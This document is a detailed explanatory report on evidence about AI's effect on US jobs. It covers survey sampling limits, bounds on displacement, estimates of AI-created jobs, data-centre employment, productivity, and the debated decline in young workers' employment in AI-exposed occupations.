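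Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. He measured exposure by the share of a job's tasks that people use Claude to automate. In a July 2026 essay, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He did see weaker hiring of young workers in exposed roles. A reassuring result could suit Anthropic, which sells AI, but McCrory wasn't repeating the company's public line. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

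Unemployment rates by occupation detect layoffs better than they detect a drop in hiring, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Atkinson and Yamco point out in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that if AI prevents a computer science graduate from ever becoming a programmer, that graduate won't appear in the figures as an unemployed programmer. Both the Economic Innovation Group's comparison and McCrory's could therefore miss a large fall in entry-level hiring.

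### How small a change the household survey can detect

When a study reports no significant effect, AI may have had little effect, or the data may have been too limited to detect one. The household survey covers around 100,000 people. A different random sample would give a slightly different answer, and this sampling error grows quickly as researchers divide the sample into smaller groups.

About 59% of adults had a job in November, so a month's sample contains roughly 59,000 workers, each representing about 2,800 others. Suppose 8% of them are aged 22 to 25, and a third of those work in exposed occupations. That leaves about 1,600 people. The standard error of an estimated count, as a share of the count, is about one divided by the square root of the number of people in the sample:

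standard error = 1 / √1,600 = 2.5%

A change between two dates has sampling error from both samples, so its standard error is √2 × 2.5% = 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7%, either way. If the survey shows a 5% fall in this group's employment, the interval runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 2%.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. If employment in this group fell by 5%, a comparison of two monthly samples would show a statistically significant fall only about 29% of the time. The rest of the time, a researcher would report no significant change despite the fall.

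| Group | People in the sample | 95% margin of error for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, one month | 1,600 | ±7% |
| The same group, averaged over 12 months | about 5,400 | ±4% |
| 168,000 young workers in a single occupation, one month | 60 | ±36% |

Averaging over a year helps less than one might expect, because the survey interviews each household for four months, skips it for eight and then interviews it for four more. A year's data therefore contain only three to four times as many different people as one month's. The true margins are also somewhat wider than these, because the survey often interviews several people in one household and chooses households in clusters.

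A gap as large as the 19% in ADP's payroll records should be visible in the household survey if it held across the country. A gap of 5% could easily go unnoticed, and for a single occupation the survey can miss even a very large drop in employment.

The unemployment comparisons have similar limits. Anthropic published the research behind McCrory's assessment in March 2026 and said it found limited evidence of an effect on employment so far. Meng and Chen note that its method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point among the most exposed workers, or about 430,000 people if those workers are a quarter of the labour force. Their own estimate, from survey data to January 2026, is a rise of 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.58. That interval rules out the possibility that anything close to Amodei's forecast has already happened, but it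 allows for up to about 250,000 more unemployed people.

### How much displacement the null results allow

Meng and Chen tried to calculate how many jobs AI could have displaced without the change being visible in the household survey. They started from surveys of how people use AI at work. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. On the dates used for the main calculation, each hour of AI use saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours).

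Meng and Chen then considered an extreme case, which they call full conversion, in which employers reduce employment by all of the time that AI saves. To compare this case with the data, they used a simple equation:

change in log employment = −q × share of work time spent using AI

Small changes in logs are close to percentage changes. The number q is the fall in employment for each unit of AI time. It is zero if AI displaces nobody and 0.36 under full conversion. Meng and Chen caution that q doesn't translate directly into a number of jobs, but they can use it to compare possible job losses with the amount of AI use.

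They calculated an upper bound for q in three steps:

1. They recreated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in the comparison occupations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.0% less growth to 7.6% more.
2. They estimated how much more time workers in the exposed occupations spend using AI. No dataset records this for every occupation, so they assumed that AI time rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Their figures imply a gap of roughly 12.8 percentage points of working time.
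3. They found the largest value of q that fits the pessimistic end of the interval. This is approximately 5.0 / 12.8 = 0.39.

If employers had turned every hour saved into lower employment, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by about 0.36 × 12.8% = 4.6% relative to the others. That is within the confidence interval, so employers could have done this without the survey showing a statistically significant decline. But the best estimate is that employment in exposed occupations grew slightly faster than in the others.

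A similar calculation based on Chandar's work gives a bound of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for full conversion. The Budget Lab result is so close to its benchmark that technical details can change the conclusion. One version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, seemed to rule out full conversion when Meng and Chen estimated its uncertainty with 499 random resamples, but not with almost two million.

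The weakest assumption is probably that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, it rose less than a quarter as steeply, although the estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, AI use would differ much less between exposed and other workers, and the upper bound would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7, so the null result would rule out very little.

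The calculation also assumes parallel trends and the same effect of AI per hour in every occupation. If demand for office work was rising for other reasons, AI could have displaced more people than the bound allows. Displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations cause the opposite error, because they widen the gap between the groups even though they still have jobs. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made several of their choices after seeing the results.

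Null results would be more informative with larger samples or wider use of AI. If the gap in AI time doubled and the confidence interval stayed the same, the bound would fall to about 0.20, well below full conversion. Finding no detectable effect in 2023, when few people used AI at work, was therefore much weaker evidence than the same result would be after several more years of growing use.

### How a group's losses disappear in the total

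*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025), a study of the household survey, finds a large fall in employment, but only among people under 30, and no significant change in total employment. These results come from the November 2026 revision, which uses data to June 2026. The first version, from 2025, linked AI exposure to lower employment overall.

Dominski and colleagues had three language models rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at four stages from the years before ChatGPT to the arrival of AI agents. They compared how employment changed between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose scores had risen by different amounts, adjusting for workers' age, education, sex, race and region. The table shows the change in the number of workers, in log points (close to percentages),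 for each additional 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the difference between a typical office job and a typical computer job.

| Workers | Change in number | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | −1.9 | −4.7 to +1.0 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | −12.0 to −4.4 |
| 30 to 49 | +0.7 | −2.5 to +3.8 |
| 50 to 64 | −0.8 | −4.5 to +2.9 |

People under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, so a fall of 8.2 among them lowers the total by about 2, which is almost exactly the estimated change for all ages. The decline among young workers could therefore account for the whole change in the total. But that change is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the other three quarters of workers add a lot of random variation and little change of their own.

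The decline came mostly from young people without a degree, and far more from office and customer service jobs than from computing jobs. Unemployment did not rise among young workers in exposed occupations, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer of them. But among college graduates of all ages, unemployment rose by 0.55 points for each 12 points of exposure, an increase that barely shows in the average for all workers.

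The same method shows no such decline among young workers before ChatGPT. But about two fifths of the estimate comes from less exposed occupations such as nursing, where employment of young workers held steady or grew, so the figure of 8.2 doesn't mean that exposed occupations lost 8% of their young workers. The result also depends heavily on the first half of 2026, since comparisons ending in 2025 give declines of only 3% to 5%. Adjusting fully for remote work can halve the estimate. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline.

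Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated what a decline among young workers would mean for the national unemployment rate. In January 2026 they reported that the share of young workers, aged 20 to 24, in the most exposed third of occupations had fallen from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labour force. If everyone missing from those jobs had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by:

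0.9 points × 0.09 = 0.08 points

Atkinson and Yamco round this to 0.1 points. The national rate rose by about 0.8 points over the same period, from 3.6% to 4.4%, so the decline could explain at most about an eighth of the increase. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some of these young people will have found other work or stayed in education. By the rough method above, the margin of error for the 0.9-point fall is about 0.8 points even with 12-month averages, so the fall is only just large enough for the survey to detect.

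A 0.08% share of the labour force is about 140,000 people, fewer than left it in November 2026 alone. The change is much larger for the age group itself, since a fall from 16.4% to 15.5% means about one in 18 of its jobs in exposed occupations had gone.

The national total also hides job losses in the sectors most exposed to AI, because employment has grown in the rest of the economy. According to a separate Dallas Fed analysis, total US employment has grown by about 2.5% since ChatGPT's release, but it has fallen by 1% in the most exposed tenth of sectors and by 5% in computer systems design. Those losses may have had causes other than AI, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom.

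## Jobs from building AI and jobs changed by using it

Some of the job growth outside the exposed sectors may come from AI. Electricians, cooling engineers and power companies build and supply the data centres that run AI models, and AI developers hire people to train and sell the models. Using AI in ordinary work affects employment differently, for instance when a bank uses a chatbot instead of a clerk to answer customers' questions. The heads of an electrical contractor and a call centre can therefore disagree about whether AI is creating or removing jobs and both be right about their own industry.

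### The Economist's million jobs

In September 2026, The Economist, in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, estimated that AI had created about one million jobs in America. The estimate rests mainly on two calculations:

- Employment in five industries at the centre of the data-centre boom, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, has risen since 2023 by about 320,000 more than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest.
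- Employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists has risen since 2022 by about 730,000 more than it would have if it had grown as fast as professional employment overall.

The Economist acknowledges that AI did not create all of these jobs, since some come from grid upgrades and other factory building. Adding the two figures may also count some people twice, because the first covers industries and the second covers occupations. An engineer at an electrical equipment company could be counted in both.

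The Economist also cites estimates that count AI jobs directly. LinkedIn found about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025, and Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates that around a million professional jobs would not exist without AI. These counts depend on what people call their jobs rather than on a trend. A company that renames a data scientist an "AI engineer" may add an AI job to the count without hiring anyone.

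### How the trend sets the answer

A figure for jobs "above trend" comes from a simple formula:

jobs above trend = starting employment × (actual growth − trend growth)

Suppose an occupation has 5 million workers and grows by 15% while other professions grow by 5%. It is then 500,000 jobs above trend. But suppose the other professions would have grown by 8% if AI had not done some of their work. Measured against that 8% trend, AI's contribution to the growing occupation is at most 350,000 jobs. Using the 5% trend adds 150,000 jobs to the estimate only because AI slowed growth in the other professions.

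The comparison also assumes that, without AI, both groups of jobs would have followed the same trend. That is doubtful for software developers, whose numbers were growing quickly long before ChatGPT. The data-centre industries have a similar problem. Manufacturing as a whole lost 93,000 jobs between January and December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an industry that held steady that year would have looked strong beside it. Workers from other builders may also have filled some of the 320,000 jobs. In the year to June, hourly pay rose nearly 8% among electrical contractors and more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing, which suggests that employers were competing for scarce workers.

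In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon reaches a much gloomier result by extending an earlier trend. Employment in information, finance, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019. If that rate had continued, employment in early 2026 would have been about 3 million higher than it was. Levanon argues that most of the missing jobs are ones that employers never opened or didn't refill.

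His figures imply that these industries had about 33.3 million workers at the end of 2019, and the official count for February 2026 was 34.4 million. That is enough to repeat the calculation with slower trends:

| Assumed growth per year after 2019 | Expected jobs, February 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (Levanon) | 37.4 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.4% | 36.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 1.0% | 35.4 million | 1.0 million |
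| 0.5% | 34.3 million | none |

A slower trend is plausible, because unemployment was falling between 2015 and 2019 and employers could hire people who had been out of work, whereas the labour force was about the same size in October 2026 as in January 2025. But Levanon points out that white-collar employment was back on its old path by late 2022. If the true trend was 1% a year, employment in these industries was then about 900,000 above that trend. They may well have overhired during the pandemic boom, but Levanon doubts that banks, insurers and consultancies did so on that scale.

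The Economist compares its estimate of a million new jobs with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have blamed on AI since mid-2023. It measures gains against a trend but counts losses only when an employer announces them, so it misses jobs that employers left unfilled. Levanon measures losses against a trend too. His total of 3 million already includes AI developers' staff in the industries he studied, so subtracting his own estimate of a million AI jobs from it would count most of those jobs twice.

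Neither total reliably measures AI's effect. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), warns about a similar method for estimating AI investment. The longer researchers extend a pre-2023 trend, the more the gap between that trend and actual investment reflects changes other than AI.

### Losses in office work

The Economist also reports that since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Secretarial work had been declining for decades as office workers took over their own typing and scheduling, so part of the 15% fall would have happened without AI. The estimate of how much depends on which earlier trend is used for comparison.

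Hiring in professional and business services is about 10% below its 2015–19 average, yet employment there rose by 151,000 in the year to August 2026. Both are possible if fewer people are leaving. Some professions that seemed vulnerable to AI have also expanded. Between 2023 and 2025, employment rose by about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market-research analysts, compared with about 2.5% nationally. The Economist suggests that AI makes such services cheaper and so increases demand for them, which is possible but can't be established from the growth figures alone.

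### A total that rises while AI-using industries shrink

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, three industries use AI and all three cut staff:

| Industry | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Finance | 150 | 144 | −6 |
| Office support | 250 | 235 | −15 |
| Data-centre building and equipment | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Health care and everything else | 450 | 470 | +20 |
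| Total | 1,000 | 1,006 | +6 |

Total employment rose by 0.6%, although every industry that uses AI shrank. Those industries lost 26 jobs, while building AI added 12. The total grew only because health care and other industries added 20 jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI caused all the other changes, it reduced employment by 14 jobs.

The official figures look partly like this. Bureau of Labor Statistics data for the year to August 2026 give the following changes:

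| Sector | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Private education and health services | +549,000 |
| Professional and business services | +151,000 |
| Construction | +115,000 |
| Manufacturing | +34,000 |
| Financial activities | −93,000 |
| Information | −114,000 |
| Government | −191,000 |
| All other sectors | +145,000 |
| Total | +596,000 |

Construction and manufacturing added 149,000 jobs, fewer than the 207,000 that information and finance lost, and much of that construction was unrelated to AI. Private education and health services provided more than 90% of the net increase in jobs. In the real economy, unlike the hypothetical one, professional and business services use AI heavily and still grew.

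Manufacturing has picked up more recently. It added 117,000 jobs from December to the following November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey says investment in AI contributed to November's gain.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, compared the two effects in October 2026. Employment in the American industries most exposed to AI had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and hiring for AI-related construction had roughly filled the gap (Human Resources Director, *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow*, 2026). Even if Briggs is right about the total, a laid-off insurance clerk can't easily become an electrician, and the new job may be in another state.

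### Faster productivity with fewer workers

In autumn 2026 the Financial Times reported calculations by Eric Basmajian, founder of the research firm EPB Research, on the industries that use AI most. Output per worker in information, finance and professional services grew by about 5% a year after 2022, compared with 2.2% a year from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

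Productivity can grow faster even when an industry's output is flat or falling. If 100 people make 100 units and their employer cuts 10 workers without losing any output, output per worker rises by 11%. If output falls to 95 units, output per worker still rises by 6%.

The firm-level gains in the Ramp data were concentrated in the information sector. Between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, the sector's output grew by 35% and its employment fell by 10%, according to Human Resources Director's calculation from official data. Output per job rose by 50% (1.35 / 0.90 = 1.50), which left it 19% above its earlier trend of about 26% growth over the period. Had the sector made the same output with its 2022 workforce, output per job would have risen by 35%, only about 7% above trend. More than half of the gain over trend thus comes from having fewer workers. Successful automation would produce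 this pattern, but so would software companies letting go of people they had never needed.

In a client note of October 26, Goldman Sachs economists found that American industries outside manufacturing that relied more on AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Both relationships were statistically significant. The pattern extended beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*). Goldman's analysts still consider the damage limited, and in August they described it as confined to "a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

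### Reasons for caution

John Burn-Murdoch, the Financial Times' chief data reporter, gave several reasons not to blame AI for all of this. Productivity in the American technology sector began to accelerate in 2022, when interest rates were rising and today's AI agents didn't exist. Companies were also correcting their pandemic hiring. And the productivity gains barely appear in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, although firms there can buy the same AI tools.

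The early start of the recent rise in American productivity growth is a strong objection to crediting AI with all of it. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the rise probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. AI's contribution could still have grown since then.

The lack of similar gains in Europe is harder to interpret, because Europeans also use AI less. *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, a Dallas Fed article by Davis, found that industries more exposed to AI had faster productivity growth in the United States but not in the European Union as a whole. Davis then compared countries by how much their residents use Anthropic's Claude. Americans used it about twice as much per person as people in the EU, and productivity growth followed exposure more closely in countries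 that used it more. On this evidence, Europe's weak result is roughly what one would expect if AI was raising productivity. But countries that use a lot of AI may also have more successful software companies, and Davis notes that the pattern doesn't establish causation.

Using Danish records, Bonin and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of the employment losses in Denmark's exposed industries to firms' adoption of AI. If the same were true in the United States, most of the relationship that Goldman found would have other causes. Denmark's economy is different, and the estimate could miss jobs that firms cut because their rivals had adopted AI. Still, the result shows that an industry's exposure can be a very poor measure of AI's effect.

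### What remains after construction

The jobs that come from building AI depend on continued investment. The Economist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American spending on chips, servers, data centres and power for AI is about $500 billion a year above its 2022 level. That is roughly $1.6 million a year for each of the 320,000 extra jobs in the data-centre industries. The ratio is so high partly because much of the money buys imported equipment, which supports jobs in other countries.

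A finished data centre needs few people. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarises a study of about 1,500 American facilities by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright. Counties that get data centres tend to be growing already, so Bahar and Wright compared them with places where developers had announced and then cancelled a project. Over the decade after a first large data centre opened, employment in data processing rose by 56%, but in a typical county this was only about 100 to 200 jobs. Local wages didn't change.

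Suppose a data centre takes 1,500 builders two years to construct and then employs 150 people. If developers start 50 a year, 100 are always under construction, employing 150,000 builders. After ten years of openings, 500 data centres employ 75,000 people. If developers then stop building, the 150,000 construction jobs end and the 75,000 jobs in the finished data centres remain.

Construction would stop adding jobs well before that. With 50 starts a year, the number of builders stays at 150,000 after the second year. It keeps rising only if developers start more data centres each year than the year before. Opposition could make that harder, since more than 100 American communities have enacted moratoriums on new ones.

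Some of the work will outlast the boom. Operators have to replace servers as they age, and electricians who wired data centres can work on the power grid or in factories. Jobs at AI developers depend less on construction than on whether customers keep paying for AI. Those jobs therefore depend on workplaces adopting AI, which may also be reducing employment in customer service and administration.

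## Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Many people start their careers in customer service or programming. At companies that use ADP for payroll, employment of workers in their early twenties in these occupations has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported this pattern in August 2025 and extended their analysis in August 2026 with records through June. The dispute over AI and entry-level jobs is mostly about what caused this pattern.

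### The 19% shortfall

The study covers full-time employees of firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure and count workers by age in each fifth. Total employment rose about 6% after November 2022, and it rose about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so the records show no general loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three.

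Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore stood at 89% of its starting level, when it would have stood at 110% had it kept pace with the rest:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 1 − 0.81 = 19%

The shortfall is measured against employment of young workers in less exposed occupations, such as truck drivers and nursing assistants, and growth in those occupations accounts for about two fifths of it. If employment there had held steady, the same decline in exposed occupations would have produced a shortfall of 11%.

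The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group in November 2022. The two changes nearly cancel in the total:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Share in November 2022 | Change in employment | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6.3 points |
| Other three fifths | 43% | +10% | +4.3 points |
| All | 100% | | −2.0 points |

The study's headline estimate of the relative decline has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%, which exaggerates how fast the decline has grown because the measure also changed. The 16% estimate, from the November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, adjusts for shocks to each worker's firm, but the current 19% estimate does not. Measured the current way, the decline grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The firm-adjusted estimates are also sensitive to how the researchers process the data, although they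 still point to a decline.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. If customers had wanted less software or customer service, older workers would probably have lost jobs too, so lower demand alone probably doesn't explain the difference between age groups.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

In ADP's records, hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 at every age. Among young workers, the departure rate has fallen at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so departures can't explain the employment gap between the two groups. The gap comes from hiring, which slowed more in the highly exposed jobs.

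Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that employment in such a narrow age band is very sensitive to a slowdown in hiring, because workers soon turn 26 and leave the band, and only new recruits can replace them. Older groups gain people every year as younger colleagues age into them, even if employers hire nobody.

Suppose an occupation employs 25 people of each age from 22 to 49. Everyone joins at 22 and nobody quits. Employers then cut their yearly intake from 25 to 20. After four years, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen from 100 to 80, but the number aged 26 to 49 is still 600, because no one hired since the cut has turned 26. A lasting one-fifth cut in hiring, with no layoffs, would thus produce a gap about as large as the one in ADP's data in roughly the time since ChatGPT's release.

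A hiring freeze would spare older workers for years, whether employers cut hiring because of AI, interest rates or anything else. Steady employment among older workers is therefore weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it first appears.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hit exposed occupations harder, because these more often require a degree and so recruit more people at 22 or later. But they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where hiring patterns in exposed and less exposed work are more alike. A general slowdown also doesn't fit well with the 10% growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations. Something appears to have reduced hiring in the exposed occupations in particular, though it may not have been AI.

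The economists Rodgers and Kassens place more weight on the general slowdown. According to CIO Dive, they describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff and recruit few new people. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This is a narrower claim than saying AI replaced these workers, because an employer that wants AI skills may still have openings for applicants who have them.

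### Automating work and assisting with it

The ADP study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it in different occupations. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation, in which the model does a task for the user, or augmentation, in which it helps the user do or learn something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the share of each occupation's AI use in each category, then tested automation, augmentation and overall use together as predictors of employment growth.

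The table shows the change in employment that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use, which is a fairly typical difference between occupations:

| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31 to 34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 41 to 49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |

Only the automation figures for the two youngest groups and the augmentation figure for workers in their forties are statistically significant at the 5% level. Later data on Claude use give similar results. An economy-wide hiring slump or a rise in interest rates wouldn't obviously harm young people more in occupations where users hand whole tasks to a chatbot than in occupations where they use it as an assistant.

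The measure has weaknesses. It covers users of one company's model, who may not resemble the staff of ADP's clients, and Claude itself does the classifying. Occupations where people delegate whole tasks to the model may also involve more standardised work, which employers could be cutting or moving abroad for reasons unrelated to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and manuals, than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge and little experience. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the relationship is no longer significant once the researchers adjust for education. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely more on practical knowledge, and that result holds after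 the same adjustment.

ADP's records show little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations, although lower demand for young workers could also have reduced their pay. Base salaries leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, and office jobs changed in several other ways after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three of these by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table uses a sample of firms present since 2018 and shows how far young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026:

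| Adjustment | Gap in growth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged. Rates are a plausible explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, but construction and other occupations hurt most by higher borrowing costs tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods. It could miss a technology company that stopped hiring in 2022 because higher rates made it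 harder to raise money from investors. However, excluding technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference to the gap, so such companies can't account for most of it.

Remote work could hurt young people in particular, because they learn from colleagues nearby and a manager may hesitate to train a beginner over video. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are largely the ones that went remote. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed reached a similar conclusion. It found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that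 AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

In ADP's records, by contrast, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The gap also appears in occupations that people can't easily do from home, including some fairly exposed ones, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Nobody has yet established why the two datasets give different results.

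The remote-work and AI explanations may overlap. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. A company that has turned its work into written instructions and shared files for remote staff may find it easier to give some of that work to a model. If so, adjusting for remote work would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

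Education is the most serious of the three challenges. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap to about 9 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. In the sample of firms present since 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer significant even at that level.

Whether to make this adjustment depends on why graduate occupations declined. If AI can do much of what universities teach, a degree is a sign of exposure to AI, and adjusting for it hides some of AI's effect. If graduates who spent part of their studies in lockdown were less prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the adjustment correctly removes a decline that AI didn't cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates of 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range.

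Comparing occupations by their share of workers with degrees gives each side some support. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which poor preparation of graduates can't explain. But where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell in general and AI exposure made much less difference, as one would expect if something other than AI had reduced demand for graduates. The comparison is limited, though, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

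### The decline before ChatGPT

Hiring in exposed occupations may have started to fall too early for generative AI to be the cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet date the slowdown to more than six months before AI could plausibly have had an effect, and regard the later fall in employment as a delayed result of that slowdown. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work was the cause.

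In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) find similar timing in unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits in each state and month. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. But the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI were responsible, one would expect the risk to keep rising as AI use spread.

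Frank and colleagues also tested whether interest rates could account for their results. When their model leaves out interest rates, exposure to AI is associated with a large increase in unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That increase is no longer statistically significant when the model allows interest rates to affect exposed and less exposed occupations differently. This is a reason not to attribute every change after that date to AI, though the test can't fully separate the two causes. Interest rates were high for most of the period in which AI spread, so a statistical model may easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

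These records also provide little information about people at the start of their careers, because recent graduates often haven't worked long enough to claim benefits. So the result doesn't directly contradict the ADP study, which finds a gap among young workers but not experienced ones.

Frank and colleagues studied graduates using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the new jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage. They were already behind before ChatGPT's release, and the release brought no sharp change. They had also fallen behind in getting well-paid jobs in general, which suggests the problem is wider than AI.

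Some of the paper's results fit that view less well. Graduates entering more exposed occupations had earned a pay premium, but it was about 70% smaller for jobs that started after ChatGPT's release. Unemployment risk also rose after the release for computing occupations in California and Washington, two centres of the technology industry. But graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks found work slightly faster after the release, which would be surprising if AI had made their training worthless.

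Frank and colleagues also cite New York Fed research on job advertisements, which found that the relative decline in exposed occupations predates ChatGPT and that advertisements for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates. This fits Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument about the age band, because if employers cut junior and senior recruitment equally, only the youngest group would shrink quickly.

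Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations followed different trends before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when much office work could continue at home. Among young workers, the position of exposed occupations relative to the least exposed improved by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since worsened by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have ended in late 2022, when the pandemic gain had disappeared.

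This is good evidence against the claim that the decline only corrected a pandemic boom. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that hiring fell in early 2022 and stayed low, because employment in a four-year age band would then keep shrinking until early 2026 as smaller groups of new hires replaced larger ones. But if high interest rates had caused the fall in hiring, hiring should have begun to recover when rates fell, and the gap should have stopped growing sooner.

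Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and state that they have not estimated AI's causal effect. AI is a plausible contributor, given the evidence about automation and the continued widening of the gap. But it is unlikely to explain all of the 19%, given the gap's early start and the effect of adjusting for education.

### National surveys and government records

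One also cannot apply the 19% to the whole country. For 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey shows a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in ADP's records. The survey's confidence interval runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead, which excludes a national gap as large as ADP's.

ADP's records and the survey nearly agree about professional, information and financial services. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 7 points behind in ADP's records but moved 25 points ahead in the survey. Part of that difference may be an artefact of the Census Bureau's 2024 change to its immigration estimates, which also changed the weights that turn survey answers into national totals. Without those weights, the survey's overall gap grows from 2.2 points to 4.7, still far below ADP's.

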